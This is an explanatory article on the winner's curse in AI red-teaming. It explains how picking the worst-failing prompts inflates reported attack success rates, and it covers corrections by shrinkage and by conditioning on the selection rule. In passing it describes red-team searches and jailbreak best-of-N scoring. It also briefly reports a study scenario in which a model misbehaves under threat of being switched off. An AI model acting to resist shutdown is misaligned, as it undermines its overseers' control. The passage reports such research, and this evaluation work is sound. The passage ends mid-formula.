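# The winner's curse in AI red-teaming, and whether shrinkage corrects inflated failure rates

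## Why failures picked from many tests look worse than they are

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to make it misbehave so that its developer learns about failures before users do. The red-teamer, who may be a person or another model, writes many prompts, collects the responses and reports the prompts that caused the worst failures. The report usually gives a failure rate for each prompt, such as 7 harmful answers out of 10 tries.

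When a red-teamer picks prompts for their high failure rates, those rates tend to overstate how often the model fails. Running the same prompts again on the same model will on average give a lower rate, because the original high scores came partly from real weakness and partly from luck. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where three petroleum engineers described the effect in 1971. When several oil companies bid for the same field, the winner is likely to be the company that overestimated the oil the most. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) note in *SOTA or Luck?* that the problem is well known in genetics and clinical trials, but that hardly anyone has looked for it in the evaluation of language models.

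### What a red-team report claims

The most common figure in red-teaming reports is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as a failure of the model. The judge is often a second language model with a written rubric. Definitions vary between reports. Anthropic, for instance, publishes an "elicitation rate" for the evaluations that its tool Bloom generates, which is the share of runs in a suite of 100 that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour being tested.

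In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched commercial and open models for odd failures, such as contradicting a user who is right. For each model and behaviour, they report the percentage of the search's 75 final outputs that violated the rubric. For unwarranted contradiction, this was 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures don't measure how often ordinary users would see the failure, because the 75 outputs are the best finds of a long search.

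Some reports give a difference from a baseline instead. Murray and colleagues translated short English questions into Malay and counted how many more of the open model Tülu 3's answers were very short. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) prefer to compare odds (failures divided by non-failures) in *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study. Their reason is that a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points.

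Any of these numbers can describe either a case (one prompt with fixed wording, given to one model under fixed settings) or a failure mode (a kind of failure that many different prompts can trigger). Reports easily switch between the two.

### Discovery and confirmation

Red-teamers try many cases in the discovery round and pick out the worst. They then measure those cases again on new data in the confirmation round, if there is one. With typical settings, for example, Murray and colleagues' search tool runs 15 searches in parallel, each writing 360 new prompts per iteration and converging after 5 to 15 iterations, for a total of 27,000 to 81,000 prompts. For confirmation, they took the top 45 prompts from each experiment, reworded each in 20 ways, and sampled 100 responses to every rewording.

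This two-stage design is routine in genetics. A genome-wide association study tests up to millions of genetic variants for a link with a trait, such as height or a disease. A variant is a place in the genome where people differ, mostly by a single letter of DNA. The strength of the link is the variant's effect size. For a disease, geneticists usually express it as an odds ratio, which is the odds of having the disease among people who carry the variant divided by the odds among people who don't.

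With so many tests, luck alone produces many apparent links. The usual safeguard is a strict limit on the p-value, the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if no real link existed. A million genetic variants with no effect would yield about 50,000 false findings at the ordinary limit of 0.05, but an average of 0.05 at the customary genome-wide significance threshold of 5×10⁻⁸.

The next step is replication, a second measurement in new people. *GWAS for serum galactose-deficient IgA1 implicates critical genes of the O-glycosylation pathway*, a study of an abnormal antibody in the blood, is a fairly typical example. Its discovery stage covered 1,195 people in a Chinese and a US cohort, and its second stage tested only the top signals, in 1,438 others. *Estimating Effect Sizes and Expected Replication Probabilities from GWAS Summary Statistics* describes a common variant of this design,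 which uses a looser threshold for discovery (10⁻⁶, say) and judges significance on both datasets combined. This is a sensible way to decide whether a link exists, but a less good way to measure its strength, because the combined figure still includes the lucky first measurement.

Geneticists found that effect sizes generally shrank between the discovery and replication stages. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) follows earlier work by Dudbridge and Newcombe in distinguishing two causes. Selection bias arises when researchers report only the results that pass a threshold, and ranking bias arises when they sort the results and look at the top ones. Red-teamers often do both in the same report.

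### A thousand cases

To see how large the effect can be, suppose a red-teamer has 1,000 cases, each with its own true failure rate, and samples each case 10 times. The selection rule is to report every case that fails at least 5 times.

The true failure rates come from a Beta(1,9) distribution. A Beta(a,b) distribution describes how a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a failure rate, varies across a population, and its mean is a/(a+b). Beta(1,9) therefore has a mean of 10%, with most rates close to zero and a few much higher. Of the 1,000 cases, about 866 have a true rate below 20%, 124 between 20% and 40%, and 10 above 40%.

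To find out how many cases the red-teamer reports, one needs the chance that a case drawn from this population fails exactly k times in 10. The formula for it is the Beta-binomial distribution, which *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse:

P(k) = C(10, k) × B(k + 1, 19 − k) / B(1, 9)

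Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to place k failures among 10 tries, and B is the Beta function, a standard integral. With these numbers, the chances can be worked out on a pocket calculator. The chance of no failures is 9/19, or 47.4%. Multiplying the chance of k failures by (10 − k)/(18 − k) gives the chance of k + 1 failures. The results are 26.3% for one failure, 13.9% for two, 7.0% for three, 3.3% for four and 1.4% for five.

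The formula that underlies shrinkage also gives the average true failure rate of the cases that failed k times as (k + 1)/20, which is enough to fill in the table.

| Failures in 10 | Expected number of cases | Measured rate | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.9 | 50% | 30% |
| 6 | 5.4 | 60% | 35% |
| 7 | 1.8 | 70% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 80% | 45% |
| 9 or 10 | 0.1 | 90% or 100% | 50% or 55% |
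| All reported cases | 21.7 | 55% | 32.5% |

The red-teamer reports about 22 cases whose measured failure rates average 55%. The true rates for those cases average 32.5%, so the measured average is inflated by 22.5 percentage points.

Most of the 22 reports come from middling cases. The 10 worst cases, with true rates above 40%, meet the rule about half the time and supply 5 of the reports. The 124 middling cases meet it only 11% of the time, but there are enough of them to supply 14. The remaining 3 or so are cases with true rates below 20% that, by chance, failed far more often than expected. All 22 had measured rates of 50% or more, but on average only 1.4 of them have a true rate that high.

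Differences from a baseline are inflated too. Against the population's average of 10%, the reported cases look 45 points worse, but they are really 22.5 points worse. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a more serious version of the problem, which they call circular analysis. Suppose a researcher builds a test scenario in which the model is under threat of being switched off, and sees no misbehaviour. The researcher keeps adjusting the scenario until some misbehaviour appears, then removes the threat and sees the rate fall. The fall doesn't show that the threat caused the misbehaviour, because the researcher tuned the scenario with the threat in it, and nearly any change would then be expected to lower the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues had to do some tuning themselves, because their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour. To limit this bias, they tested each adjustment on randomly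 drawn versions of the scenario and randomly drawn models.

### What makes the inflation grow

The strictness of the rule is the easiest thing to vary. This table keeps the same 1,000 cases and 10 samples each.

| Selection rule | Cases reported | Measured rate | True rate | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | none |
| At least 1 failure | 526 | 19% | 14.5% | 4.5 points |
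| At least 3 failures | 124 | 37% | 23.5% | 13.5 points |
| At least 5 failures | 22 | 55% | 32.5% | 22.5 points |
| At least 7 failures | 2 | 73% | 41.5% | 31.5 points |

The top row matters as much as the others. Each of the 1,000 measurements is unbiased on its own, and there is no winner's curse if the red-teamer reports all of them or chooses which cases to report before seeing any results. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tuning prompts on a benchmark. The winning prompt's score during the search and the same tuning procedure's performance on new data are different quantities, and they are equivalent only when there was no search.

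Taking more samples per case reduces the inflation. If the red-teamer takes n samples of each case and reports those that fail at least half the time, the average measured rate among reported cases is 55% for any even n, and the inflation is 4.5/(10 + n). That is 22.5 percentage points for 10 samples, 15 for 20, and about 4 for 100. The report also gets shorter, since only about 3 of the 1,000 cases still meet that threshold at 100 samples.

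The number of cases has a subtler effect. Under a fixed threshold, testing ten times as many cases gives ten times as many reports with the same average inflation. But a red-teamer who reports only the single worst case is in a different position:

- With 10 cases to choose from, the worst one measures 34% on average and has a true rate of 22%.
- With 100 cases, it measures 57%, and the true rate is 34%.
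- With 1,000 cases, it measures 75%, and the true rate is 42%.

Searching harder does turn up worse cases. It just turns up impressive-looking numbers faster.

The inflation also depends on how much the true rates vary. If all 1,000 cases had a true rate of exactly 10%, one or two would still pass the 5-in-10 rule. Their measured rates would average 51%, and everything above 10% would be luck. Xu and colleagues find a similar effect on leaderboards, where the winner's curse is worst when many models perform at nearly the same level. Their figures are small by red-teaming standards because benchmarks have many more items than a red-teamer has samples per prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that selection added 0.9 points to the 79.2% score of the two models tied for first place. Still, 7 of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025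 were smaller than 0.9 points.

Geneticists describe the same dependence in terms of power, the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size. According to *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases*, the bias is most prominent when power is low and the threshold for selecting results is strict. *Resampling to Address the Winner's Curse in Genetic Association Analysis* adds that the bias falls as the true effect gets larger and as the study records more events. A red-teamer who samples each of several thousand prompts a few times and publishes the top ten is running a low-powered study with a strict threshold.

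This arithmetic holds for language models, at least in one task closely related to red-teaming. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) had a model write four new versions of its own instructions, kept the version that scored best on a small sample of questions, and checked it on questions held back from the selection. In nine settings, with samples of 8 to 256 questions, the ratio of true to measured advantage was about what would be expected from sampling noise alone.

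### Three quantities under one name

So far "true rate" has meant the long-run failure rate of a fixed prompt, but a reader of a red-team report may well want to know something else. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the statistical distinction between an estimate, which is the number a test produces, and an estimand, which is the exact quantity someone wants that number to measure. The same "55%" can be an estimate of at least three different estimands.

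A prompt's **retest failure rate** is the share of new responses that fail when the same prompt is run again under the same settings. This is the quantity to be estimated in the 1,000-case example, and it averages 32.5% over the reported cases.

A failure mode's rate on fresh prompts can be very different from its rate on the prompt that first revealed it. Fresh prompts are newly written to bring out the same failure mode and played no part in its discovery. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 2+5=7 in several dozen wordings, 20 times each. The model answered "no" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Retesting the first wording would confirm a failure rate of 100%, with no inflation to correct, but that rate would still be a poor guide to how often the model gets simple sums wrong when people ask in their own words.

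*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) targets this second quantity directly. Its method searches over descriptions of query categories, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles," instead of single prompts. A separate model writes many queries that fit the description, and the category's score is the average score of the responses. The winner's curse remains because the method still searches many categories for the worst, but the score at least refers to something a user might run into.

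If a prompt fails with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one failure in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises quickly with N. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% using the best of 392 responses per prompt, while another scored 31% using a single response. With 392 attempts, even a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 98% chance of failing at least once.

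How much harm an inflated p does here depends on the size of p. A prompt with a true failure rate of 32.5% has a 98% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. Using the inflated rate of 55% raises that to 99.97%, and nobody would act differently on the two figures. Inflation matters more when failures are rare. Over 100 attempts, a rate of 1% gives a 63% chance of at least one failure, while a rate of 0.1% gives about 10%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worry about rare failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, because a model may look safe in a small test and then fail somewhere among billions of requests.

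The number of prompts that "can fail" also depends on N. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), 771 of 5,694 prompts produced an unsafe response from a Qwen model at least once in 5 tries, and 1,554 did so in 150 tries. The overall share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. In the worked example's Beta(1,9) population, about 94% of cases would fail at least once in 150 tries, compared with 27% of these real prompts, so real failure rates can be much more skewed than the example assumes.

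Whichever quantity one picks, it depends on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) treats harmfulness as something that can't be observed directly, so a success rate partly reflects the judge's criteria. Chouldechova and colleagues show the effect of an imperfect judge with an example in which two models both fail on exactly half of all attempts. The judge is right 80% of the time on each model, but it overcounts failures for one and undercounts them for the other, so their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. Sampling more responses will not fix this, and neither will a correction for the winner's curse, which addresses only sampling error.

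Researchers disagree about how to deal with that luck. One approach is to shrink each estimate toward the average of everything tested, moving noisier estimates further. Another is to correct each reported rate for the selection rule it had to pass, without using the other cases. A third is to set the discovery numbers aside and measure again, which requires more samples. Some researchers deny that an attack has a fixed success rate at all. If they are right, there is no true rate of 32.5% to recover.

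## The case for shrinking toward everything that was tested

When a red-teamer reports 22 cases out of 1,000, statisticians who favour shrinkage treat the results of the other 978 as evidence about the 22. In the worked example, a prompt that failed 5 times in 10 was more likely to have a middling failure rate and an unlucky sample than to truly fail half the time. The other results show how much more likely, so the red-teamer can estimate the inflation and remove it without sampling new responses.

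### A weighted average

The simplest version of the calculation assumes normal distributions throughout. Suppose the true values μ of all the tested cases follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². Each measurement x equals the true value plus a normal error with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of a particular true value, given the measurement, is proportional to the product of the two densities:

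exp[−(μ − m)² / 2τ²] × exp[−(x − μ)² / 2σ²]

Collecting the terms in μ gives another normal density. Its mean, known as the posterior mean because it takes the data into account, is

m + w(x − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The estimate keeps a fraction w of the distance between the measurement and the population average. If the cases differ a lot and the measurements are precise, w is close to 1 and each estimate stays near its measurement. If the measurements are mostly noise, w is close to 0 and every estimate ends up near the average.

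In the 1,000-case example, the true failure rates have a variance of 0.0082. The sampling error of a rate based on 10 tries happens to have the same variance, averaged over the population. That makes w one half, so a measured 50% moves halfway to the population average of 10%, which gives 30%. With 100 tries per case, w would be 0.91 and the same 50% would become 46%.

We don't know m and τ² in advance, but we can estimate them from the full set of measurements. The average of the measurements estimates m. Their variance estimates τ² + σ², so subtracting the sampling variance σ² gives an estimate of τ². This method is called empirical Bayes, and it estimates the population's distribution from the data instead of assuming it.

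Charles Stein and Willard James showed that multiplying three or more measurements, each with an error variance of 1, by 1 − (p − 2)/Σx² reduces their total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. Here p is the number of measurements and Σx² is the sum of their squares. *Empirical Bayes and Selective Inference* (García Rasines and Young, 2022) shows that this multiplier is an estimate of w for a population with mean zero.

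The proof doesn't assume that the true values come from any population, so it is hard to dismiss shrinkage as a product of Bayesian assumptions. But the guarantee covers only the total error over all cases. A red-teamer cares about the few cases with the highest measured failure rates, and how well shrinkage corrects those depends on the population the true values come from.

### Tweedie's formula

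A normal distribution fits red-team results badly, because most prompts rarely cause failures and a few often do. Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956, still requires normal errors, with variance σ², but allows the true values to have any distribution π.

Let f(x) be the density of all the measured results, which one can picture as a smoothed histogram. It combines the unknown π with the normal error density φ:

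f(x) = ∫ π(μ) φ(x − μ) dμ

Differentiating φ with respect to x brings down a factor of (μ − x)/σ². The slope f′(x) therefore equals f(x)/σ² times the average of μ − x among cases that measured x. Rearranging gives

E(μ | x) = x + σ² × d/dx log f(x)

The left side is the average true value of the cases that measured x. The right side contains x, the error variance and the density of the measured results, but not π. Forde and colleagues call the absence of π amazing. In genetics, π would be the distribution of true effects across the whole genome.

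The formula also explains the winner's curse. In the upper tail, f falls as x grows, so more cases lie just below any given result than just above it. Noise is therefore more likely to have pushed a result there up from a lower value than down from a higher one. If the number of results halves with each further standard error, log f falls by 0.69 per standard error, and the formula shrinks a result of 4 standard errors to 3.31. If f is normal, the formula reduces to the weighted average above.

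Using Tweedie's formula requires estimating the slope of log f. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines the merits and limits of doing so. García Rasines's lecture notes, *Selective Inference*, describe the usual method, which is to sort the results into bins, count the results in each bin, and fit a smooth polynomial to the logarithm of the counts.

The notes also describe a simulation by Efron that tested whether estimating the density spoils the correction. Each of the 100 runs had 1,000 true values from an exponential distribution with mean 1, all measured with a standard error of 1, and Efron corrected the 20 largest and 20 smallest results. With the exact density, the formula would subtract almost exactly 1 from every large result. García Rasines and Young are convinced by Efron's evidence that the correction protects against selection bias.

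Tweedie's formula suits red-team scores on a continuous scale, or failure rates from many samples per prompt. It is less suitable for failure rates from 10 tries per prompt, because these can take only eleven values and their errors are far from normal when the true rate is near zero.

### Counting failures

For small counts, the natural choice is the beta-binomial model. The population of true rates has a Beta(a,b) distribution, with density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). At a true rate of p, the chance of k failures in n tries is proportional to p^k × (1−p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two gives

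p^(a+k−1) × (1−p)^(b+n−k−1)

This is the shape of a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) distribution, and its mean is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

In effect, the red-teamer adds *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary non-failures to every case. With Beta(1,9), that is one failure and nine non-failures. The estimate is again a weighted average of the measured rate and the population average, with weight *w* = *n*/(*n* + *a* + *b*) on the measured rate, which is why the normal version gave exactly the right answer earlier.

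In the 1,000-case example, shrinkage changes the estimate for 5 failures in 10 to 6/20, or 30%, and for 7 in 10 to 8/20, or 40%. Across all the reported cases, it lowers the average from 55% to the true 32.5%. The formula doesn't depend on the selection rule. If the red-teamer had reported only cases with at least 7 failures, the same calculation would have given 41.5%, which is also correct.

The correction is right on average, but individual cases still vary. Among cases with 5 failures in 10, about two-thirds have true rates between 20% and 40%, and about 3% have a true rate of 50% or more.

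Shrinkage also raises the lowest estimates. A case with no failures in 10 tries gets an estimate of 5%. Allowing for uncertainty about its true failure rate, there is an 84% chance of at least one failure in the next 100 tries, whereas the measured 0%, taken literally, implies there will be none.

*DIAG* (2026), a method for generating mathematics training data, uses the same formula to decide which topics to sample from. It estimates how often a question on each topic yields a usable pair of better and worse answers. When a topic has had few questions, its estimate stays near the overall rate, so a few early successes by chance don't lead the method to sample that topic too heavily. *DIAG* sets a + b to a small constant chosen by hand, but a red-teamer with a thousand cases can choose a better value.

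### Fitting the population

The usual way to find a and b is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. If case i failed kᵢ times in nᵢ tries, its probability is the Beta-binomial formula from the worked example, with a and b left open:

P(kᵢ) = C(nᵢ, kᵢ) × B(a + kᵢ, b + nᵢ − kᵢ) / B(a, b)

A computer adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over every tested case and searches for the a and b that give the largest sum. The cases can have different numbers of tries.

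The overall failure rate largely determines the ratio a/(a + b). The sum a + b depends on how much more the counts vary than chance alone would explain. In the worked example, 474 cases had no failures. If every case had a true rate of exactly 10%, only about 349 would have none, and far fewer than in the example would have 5 or more. The excess at both ends is a sign that the true rates differ.

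Fitting can distinguish between populations that look similar. Beta(2,18) also has a mean of 10%, but its rates vary less, and it would produce 421 cases with no failures and between 10 and 11 with 5 or more. Results that exactly matched the Beta(1,9) predictions would be about four million times as probable under Beta(1,9) as under Beta(2,18). An observed 5 failures in 10 would shrink to 23% under Beta(2,18), compared with 30% under Beta(1,9).

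With 1,000 cases, the fitted value of a + b, whose true value is 10, has a standard error of about 1, which shifts the 30% estimate by about one percentage point. With only 50 cases, the standard error is about 5, and the 30% estimate could easily come out at 26% or 37% instead. Efron points out that empirical Bayes needs large numbers of parallel problems to be effective, and automated red-teaming has plenty of them.

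A small drawback of fitting a population and then treating it as known is that the ranges around the estimates are too narrow. For the normal version, García Rasines and Young give a wider interval that allows for this, and Efron attributes that interval to Carl Morris.

### Why the selection rule drops out

A Bayesian correction for selection doesn't need to include how the cases were selected. "Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference", a 1994 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, addresses this. García Rasines's notes quote its central point, that Bayesian posteriors are "already fully conditioned on the data". The posterior describes what the true rate might be, given all the results. The red-teamer used those same results to identify the case with the most failures, so also conditioning on its having the most failures doesn't change the posterior.

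Lu and Deng (2016) express the argument mathematically in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*. Given all the measurements X₁ to Xₚ, the winner's expected true value doesn't change when we also condition on its measurement being the largest, because the measurements already imply that.

Dawid wasn't entirely comfortable with this. A Bayesian analysis with a very spread-out prior (the distribution assumed before seeing the data) gives almost the same answer as taking the measurement at face value, which everyone agrees is wrong after selection. Dawid blamed the priors that statisticians choose for convenience.

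Senn (2008) explains in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* that anyone who writes down a complete prior claims to know the whole population of true values. In a follow-up, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) drew samples of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 values from a normal distribution and found that even 1,000 gave only a fair picture of its shape. Compared with the knowledge such a prior claims, the results of nine other treatments in the same experiment are, in Senn's word, "paltry", and it hardly matters that one treatment beat them.

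Senn's 2008 article also checks the claim by simulation. Each run generated ten true values with variance 1 and measured each with an error variance of 4, so w should be 0.2. In 500 runs Senn kept one of the ten at random, and in another 500 he kept the one with the highest measurement. The slope of true value on measured value was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measurements, but a given measurement predicted about the same true value in both groups.

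Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) give a short general proof in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. They work at Meta on A/B tests, which compare randomly chosen users who get a product change with users who don't. Companies launch the changes that test best, so the estimated effects of those changes are subject to the winner's curse.

In red-teaming terms, let π(p) be the population of true rates, f(k | p) the chance of k failures at a true rate of p, and S the set of counts that the selection rule accepts. Among the reported cases, the joint distribution of rates and counts is

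π(p) × f(k | p) / P(S), for k in S

where P(S) is the share of all cases that meet the rule. Adding this up over every possible p gives the share of reported cases with k failures, which is m(k)/P(S), where m(k) is the share of the whole population with k failures. The posterior is the first quantity divided by the second. P(S) appears in both and cancels, leaving

π(p) × f(k | p) / m(k)

which is the ordinary posterior, without selection.

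In the worked example, about 14 cases have exactly 5 failures, and their true rates average 30%. Discarding every case with fewer than 5 failures doesn't change that average.

García Rasines explains the cancellation by two opposing effects of selection. Selection inflates the results of any given case, and correcting for this means dividing by the chance that a case with its true rate would be selected. But selection also makes cases with high true rates more common in the report, and correcting for that means multiplying by the same chance. When true rates and results are drawn together and then selected, both corrections apply and they cancel.

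Mudd and colleagues tested the theorem on 10,000 simulated experiments, keeping those that passed a significance test at the 5% level. The uncorrected estimates were too high on average, while the errors in the shrunken estimates centred on zero. They then examined 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Simple shrinkage reduced the average gap between the first estimate and the repeat by 12%, and a hybrid that shrinks extreme results less reduced it by 21%. Simple shrinkage had pulled the winners down too far, because a few of the tested changes really did have unusually large effects.

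This test used new data, so it is stronger evidence than a simulation, but we can learn little from it about severe selection. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in a shorter paper with the same title, report that the uncorrected 90% intervals contained the repeat result 92% of the time. Selection can't have distorted these results much, so most of the gain probably came from reducing noise.

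### What has to be true

The theorem requires each reported case to be a separate draw from the population. Senn's 2013 article gives an example where this fails. Someone takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them at random into ten samples of 20, and reports the highest sample. A Bayesian does have to allow for that choice.

The red-teaming equivalent is to run a single prompt in ten batches of 10 and report the worst batch. If the prompt's true failure rate is 10%, the worst batch will average about 26%. Applying the beta-binomial formula to that batch gives 18%, which is still too high. All ten batches have the same true rate, so choosing the worst one selects only for luck and can't favour a higher true rate. The remedy is to use all 100 responses. If 10 of them are failures, the formula gives 11/110, or 10%.

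Shrinkage also has to be toward the right population. In a remark published with Senn's 2013 article, Dawid warned that choosing what to estimate after seeing the data can "enormously" inflate the influence of the prior.

The records have to include every tested case, even those that never failed. Suppose the red-teamer in the worked example saved only the 526 cases that failed at least once. Their measured rates average 19% and vary less than chance alone would produce if every case had a true rate of 19%. A standard fit would therefore estimate no variation in the true rates and shrink every estimate to 19%, including those for the cases with 5 failures, whose true rates average 30%. A more careful fit could account for the missing cases with no failures, but only if the red-teamer knew what was missing.

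Finally, selection has to depend only on the data that go into the estimate. Mudd and colleagues simulated a company that launches a change only if it does well on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, and then estimates its effect on one. Simple shrinkage overcorrected more when the two true effects were more closely related, because passing the second test was evidence that the analysis ignored. It still had less bias and a smaller average error than the uncorrected estimate. A red-teamer who picks prompts partly for how alarming the responses look may create a similar problem. If alarming responses tend to come from prompts that fail often, shrinkage based on failure counts alone will pull the estimates too low.

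### Pooling in language-model evaluation

Researchers already pool results in this way when they evaluate language models, but mostly to get more precise estimates from small samples. The studies below show that pooling works on this kind of data. None of them picked out the worst cases, shrank their scores and tested them again, so they don't show whether pooling corrects the inflation in red-team reports.

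Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimated how accurate a model is on a narrow topic when a benchmark has only a few questions about it. They tested four small open models on 12 multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU and HellaSwag, with between 40 and more than 200 groups of questions per dataset. They shrank each group's accuracy toward a prediction based on the model, the text of the topic and the model's confidence, rather than shrinking every group toward one average. The formula is the weighted average from the normal version, with that prediction in place of m.

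To measure the benefit, they drew small samples, in which some groups had as few as 10 questions, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full dataset. Across 1,000 repetitions, the shrunken estimates had a mean squared error about 30% lower than plain averages and 20% lower than the predictions alone. Their 95% confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, though on some datasets they covered the true value somewhat less than 95% of the time. On text-generation tasks from the BIG-bench collection, however, plain averages had a slightly lower error than the shrunken estimates.

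All these errors are averages over every group, so a method can have a low average error and still have large errors on the ten highest scores, which are the ones a red-team report would contain.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, study pass@k, the chance that a model solves a programming task at least once in k attempts. This is closer to red-teaming, because it has the same form as the chance that a prompt causes at least one failure in N attempts. The standard estimate needs at least k samples for every task, so large values of k require many samples (*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, 2025). Verine and colleagues estimate how success rates are distributed across tasks and use that distribution to predict the pass@k curve from fewer samples. They tested this on the programming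 benchmarks CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval.

The calculation averages over all the rates a case might have. In the worked example, this gives a case with 5 failures in 10 tries a 94% chance of failing at least once in 10 more. Using only the single estimate of 30% would give 97%, because that ignores the possibility that the true rate is much lower.

Verine and colleagues also found that adding a separate group for tasks the model never solves was particularly informative when many tasks had success rates close to zero. Red-teamers may need the same adjustment, since a model may refuse some prompts every time, and a Beta distribution assigns zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero.

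*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the same kind of model for error bars on pass@k across a whole dataset. It calls the conventional alternative unclear.

The UK AI Security Institute has turned the idea into a software package. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for layered results, such as repeated attempts at a question, questions within a subject and subjects within a benchmark, in which the estimates for each layer use information from the others. One motive is cost. According to the institute's announcement of *HiBayES*, a single agentic task, in which the model works through many steps with tools, can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, so evaluators often have to make do with small samples.

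The institute tried the framework in three situations: one model on several benchmarks, two models compared across subjects, and several models on GAIA, a benchmark of agentic tasks. In the comparison of two models, it found differences similar to those from conventional tests and gave a fuller account of the uncertainty. On GAIA, the models solved some tasks every time and others never. A beta-binomial model fitted those results better than a plain binomial one, which allows for no differences between tasks beyond chance and the factors the analyst has listed.

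## The case for correcting for the selection rule, or measuring afresh

Shrinkage corrects each prompt's estimated failure rate using the results from the other prompts. A developer who receives a report about one prompt may object that its failure rate has nothing to do with the other 978. Some statisticians therefore correct an estimate only for the selection rule it had to pass. Others distrust any correction based on the discovery results and want new measurements.

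### Fixed rates and redrawn rates

The proof that selection drops out assumed that each reported case comes with its own true rate. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2018) shows what happens when this fails, using an example about students. Their abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each test score is the student's ability plus a normal error with variance 1, and a college admits everyone with a positive score.

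Suppose a college professor estimates the ability of a student who scored 1. The measurement has a weight of one half, so the estimate is 0.5. The admission rule doesn't change this, because each student already had both an ability and a score when the college admitted or rejected them as a pair.

A high-school teacher has to make the same estimate but sees only positive scores, as if each student retook the test until the score came out positive. Weak students then appear among the positive scores as often as strong ones, so a score of 1 is weaker evidence of ability, and the estimate falls to about 0.1.

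Mandel and Rinott (2007), in *On statistical inference under selection bias*, work through the same distinction with counts. A scientist runs experiments of 20 trials each and consults a statistician only about those with no successes or one. The statistician starts with a flat prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely. Suppose an experiment had one success:

- If each experiment has its own success rate, the 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 23.8%, exactly as it would without selection.
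- If all the experiments share one rate, it runs from 6.2% to 97.8%. That is hardly narrower than the 2.5% to 97.5% the statistician would have given before seeing any data.

The second interval is so wide because a scientist who keeps repeating one experiment will eventually get such a result whatever the rate is, so the result is almost no evidence about the rate.

In the shrinkage proof, the joint distribution of rates and counts had P(S) as its denominator, which cancelled. When the rate is fixed, the joint distribution is instead

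π(p) × f(k | p) / P(S | p)

P(S | p), the chance that a case with true failure rate p meets the selection rule, varies with p, so it does not cancel out of the calculation. When the rule selects high failure counts, dividing by P(S | p) gives more weight to low rates.

A discovery round with 1,000 unrelated prompts, each run in one batch of 10, is like the professor's class. Running one prompt in batch after batch until a batch has 5 failures is like the teacher's. Automated searches can fall in between, because they may generate dozens of near-copies of a promising prompt. If the copies have almost the same failure rate, picking the one with the most observed failures selects mostly for luck.

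As a partial remedy, Senn suggests a hierarchical model, which also puts a distribution on the population itself. In Senn's example, as Yekutieli describes it, the treatments belong to a class of compounds with its own average effect. The estimate for the best treatment then depends on how many others there were and how they did on average. A red-teamer could model a family of rewordings the same way.

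Even when rates are redrawn, a Bayesian needs a prior that realistically describes the population of true rates. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 true values, most of them close to zero, and selected the 932 whose measurements passed a significance test. With the true population as the prior, 95% intervals covered 95.3% of the selected values. With a flat prior, they covered 95.1% of all the values but only 65.4% of the selected ones. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, also questions the conventional view that a Bayesian never needs to adjust for selection.

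Mandel and Rinott also give a reason to care about the reported cases in particular. Suppose every experiment has a success rate above 25%, and the scientist computes ordinary 95% intervals for all of them. Less than 2.5% of the experiments produce zero or one success, so 95% of the scientist's intervals can still contain the true rate. But the statistician sees only those few experiments, and all of the intervals for them are wrong. Someone reading a red-team report likewise sees only selected cases.

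### Correcting for the threshold

If the developer knows only that a case had to fail at least 5 times in 10, the natural correction is the conditional likelihood. It is the probability of the result, given that it passed the threshold. By the definition of conditional probability, we divide the ordinary chance of k failures by the chance of passing:

L(p) = C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10−k) / P(5 or more failures | p)

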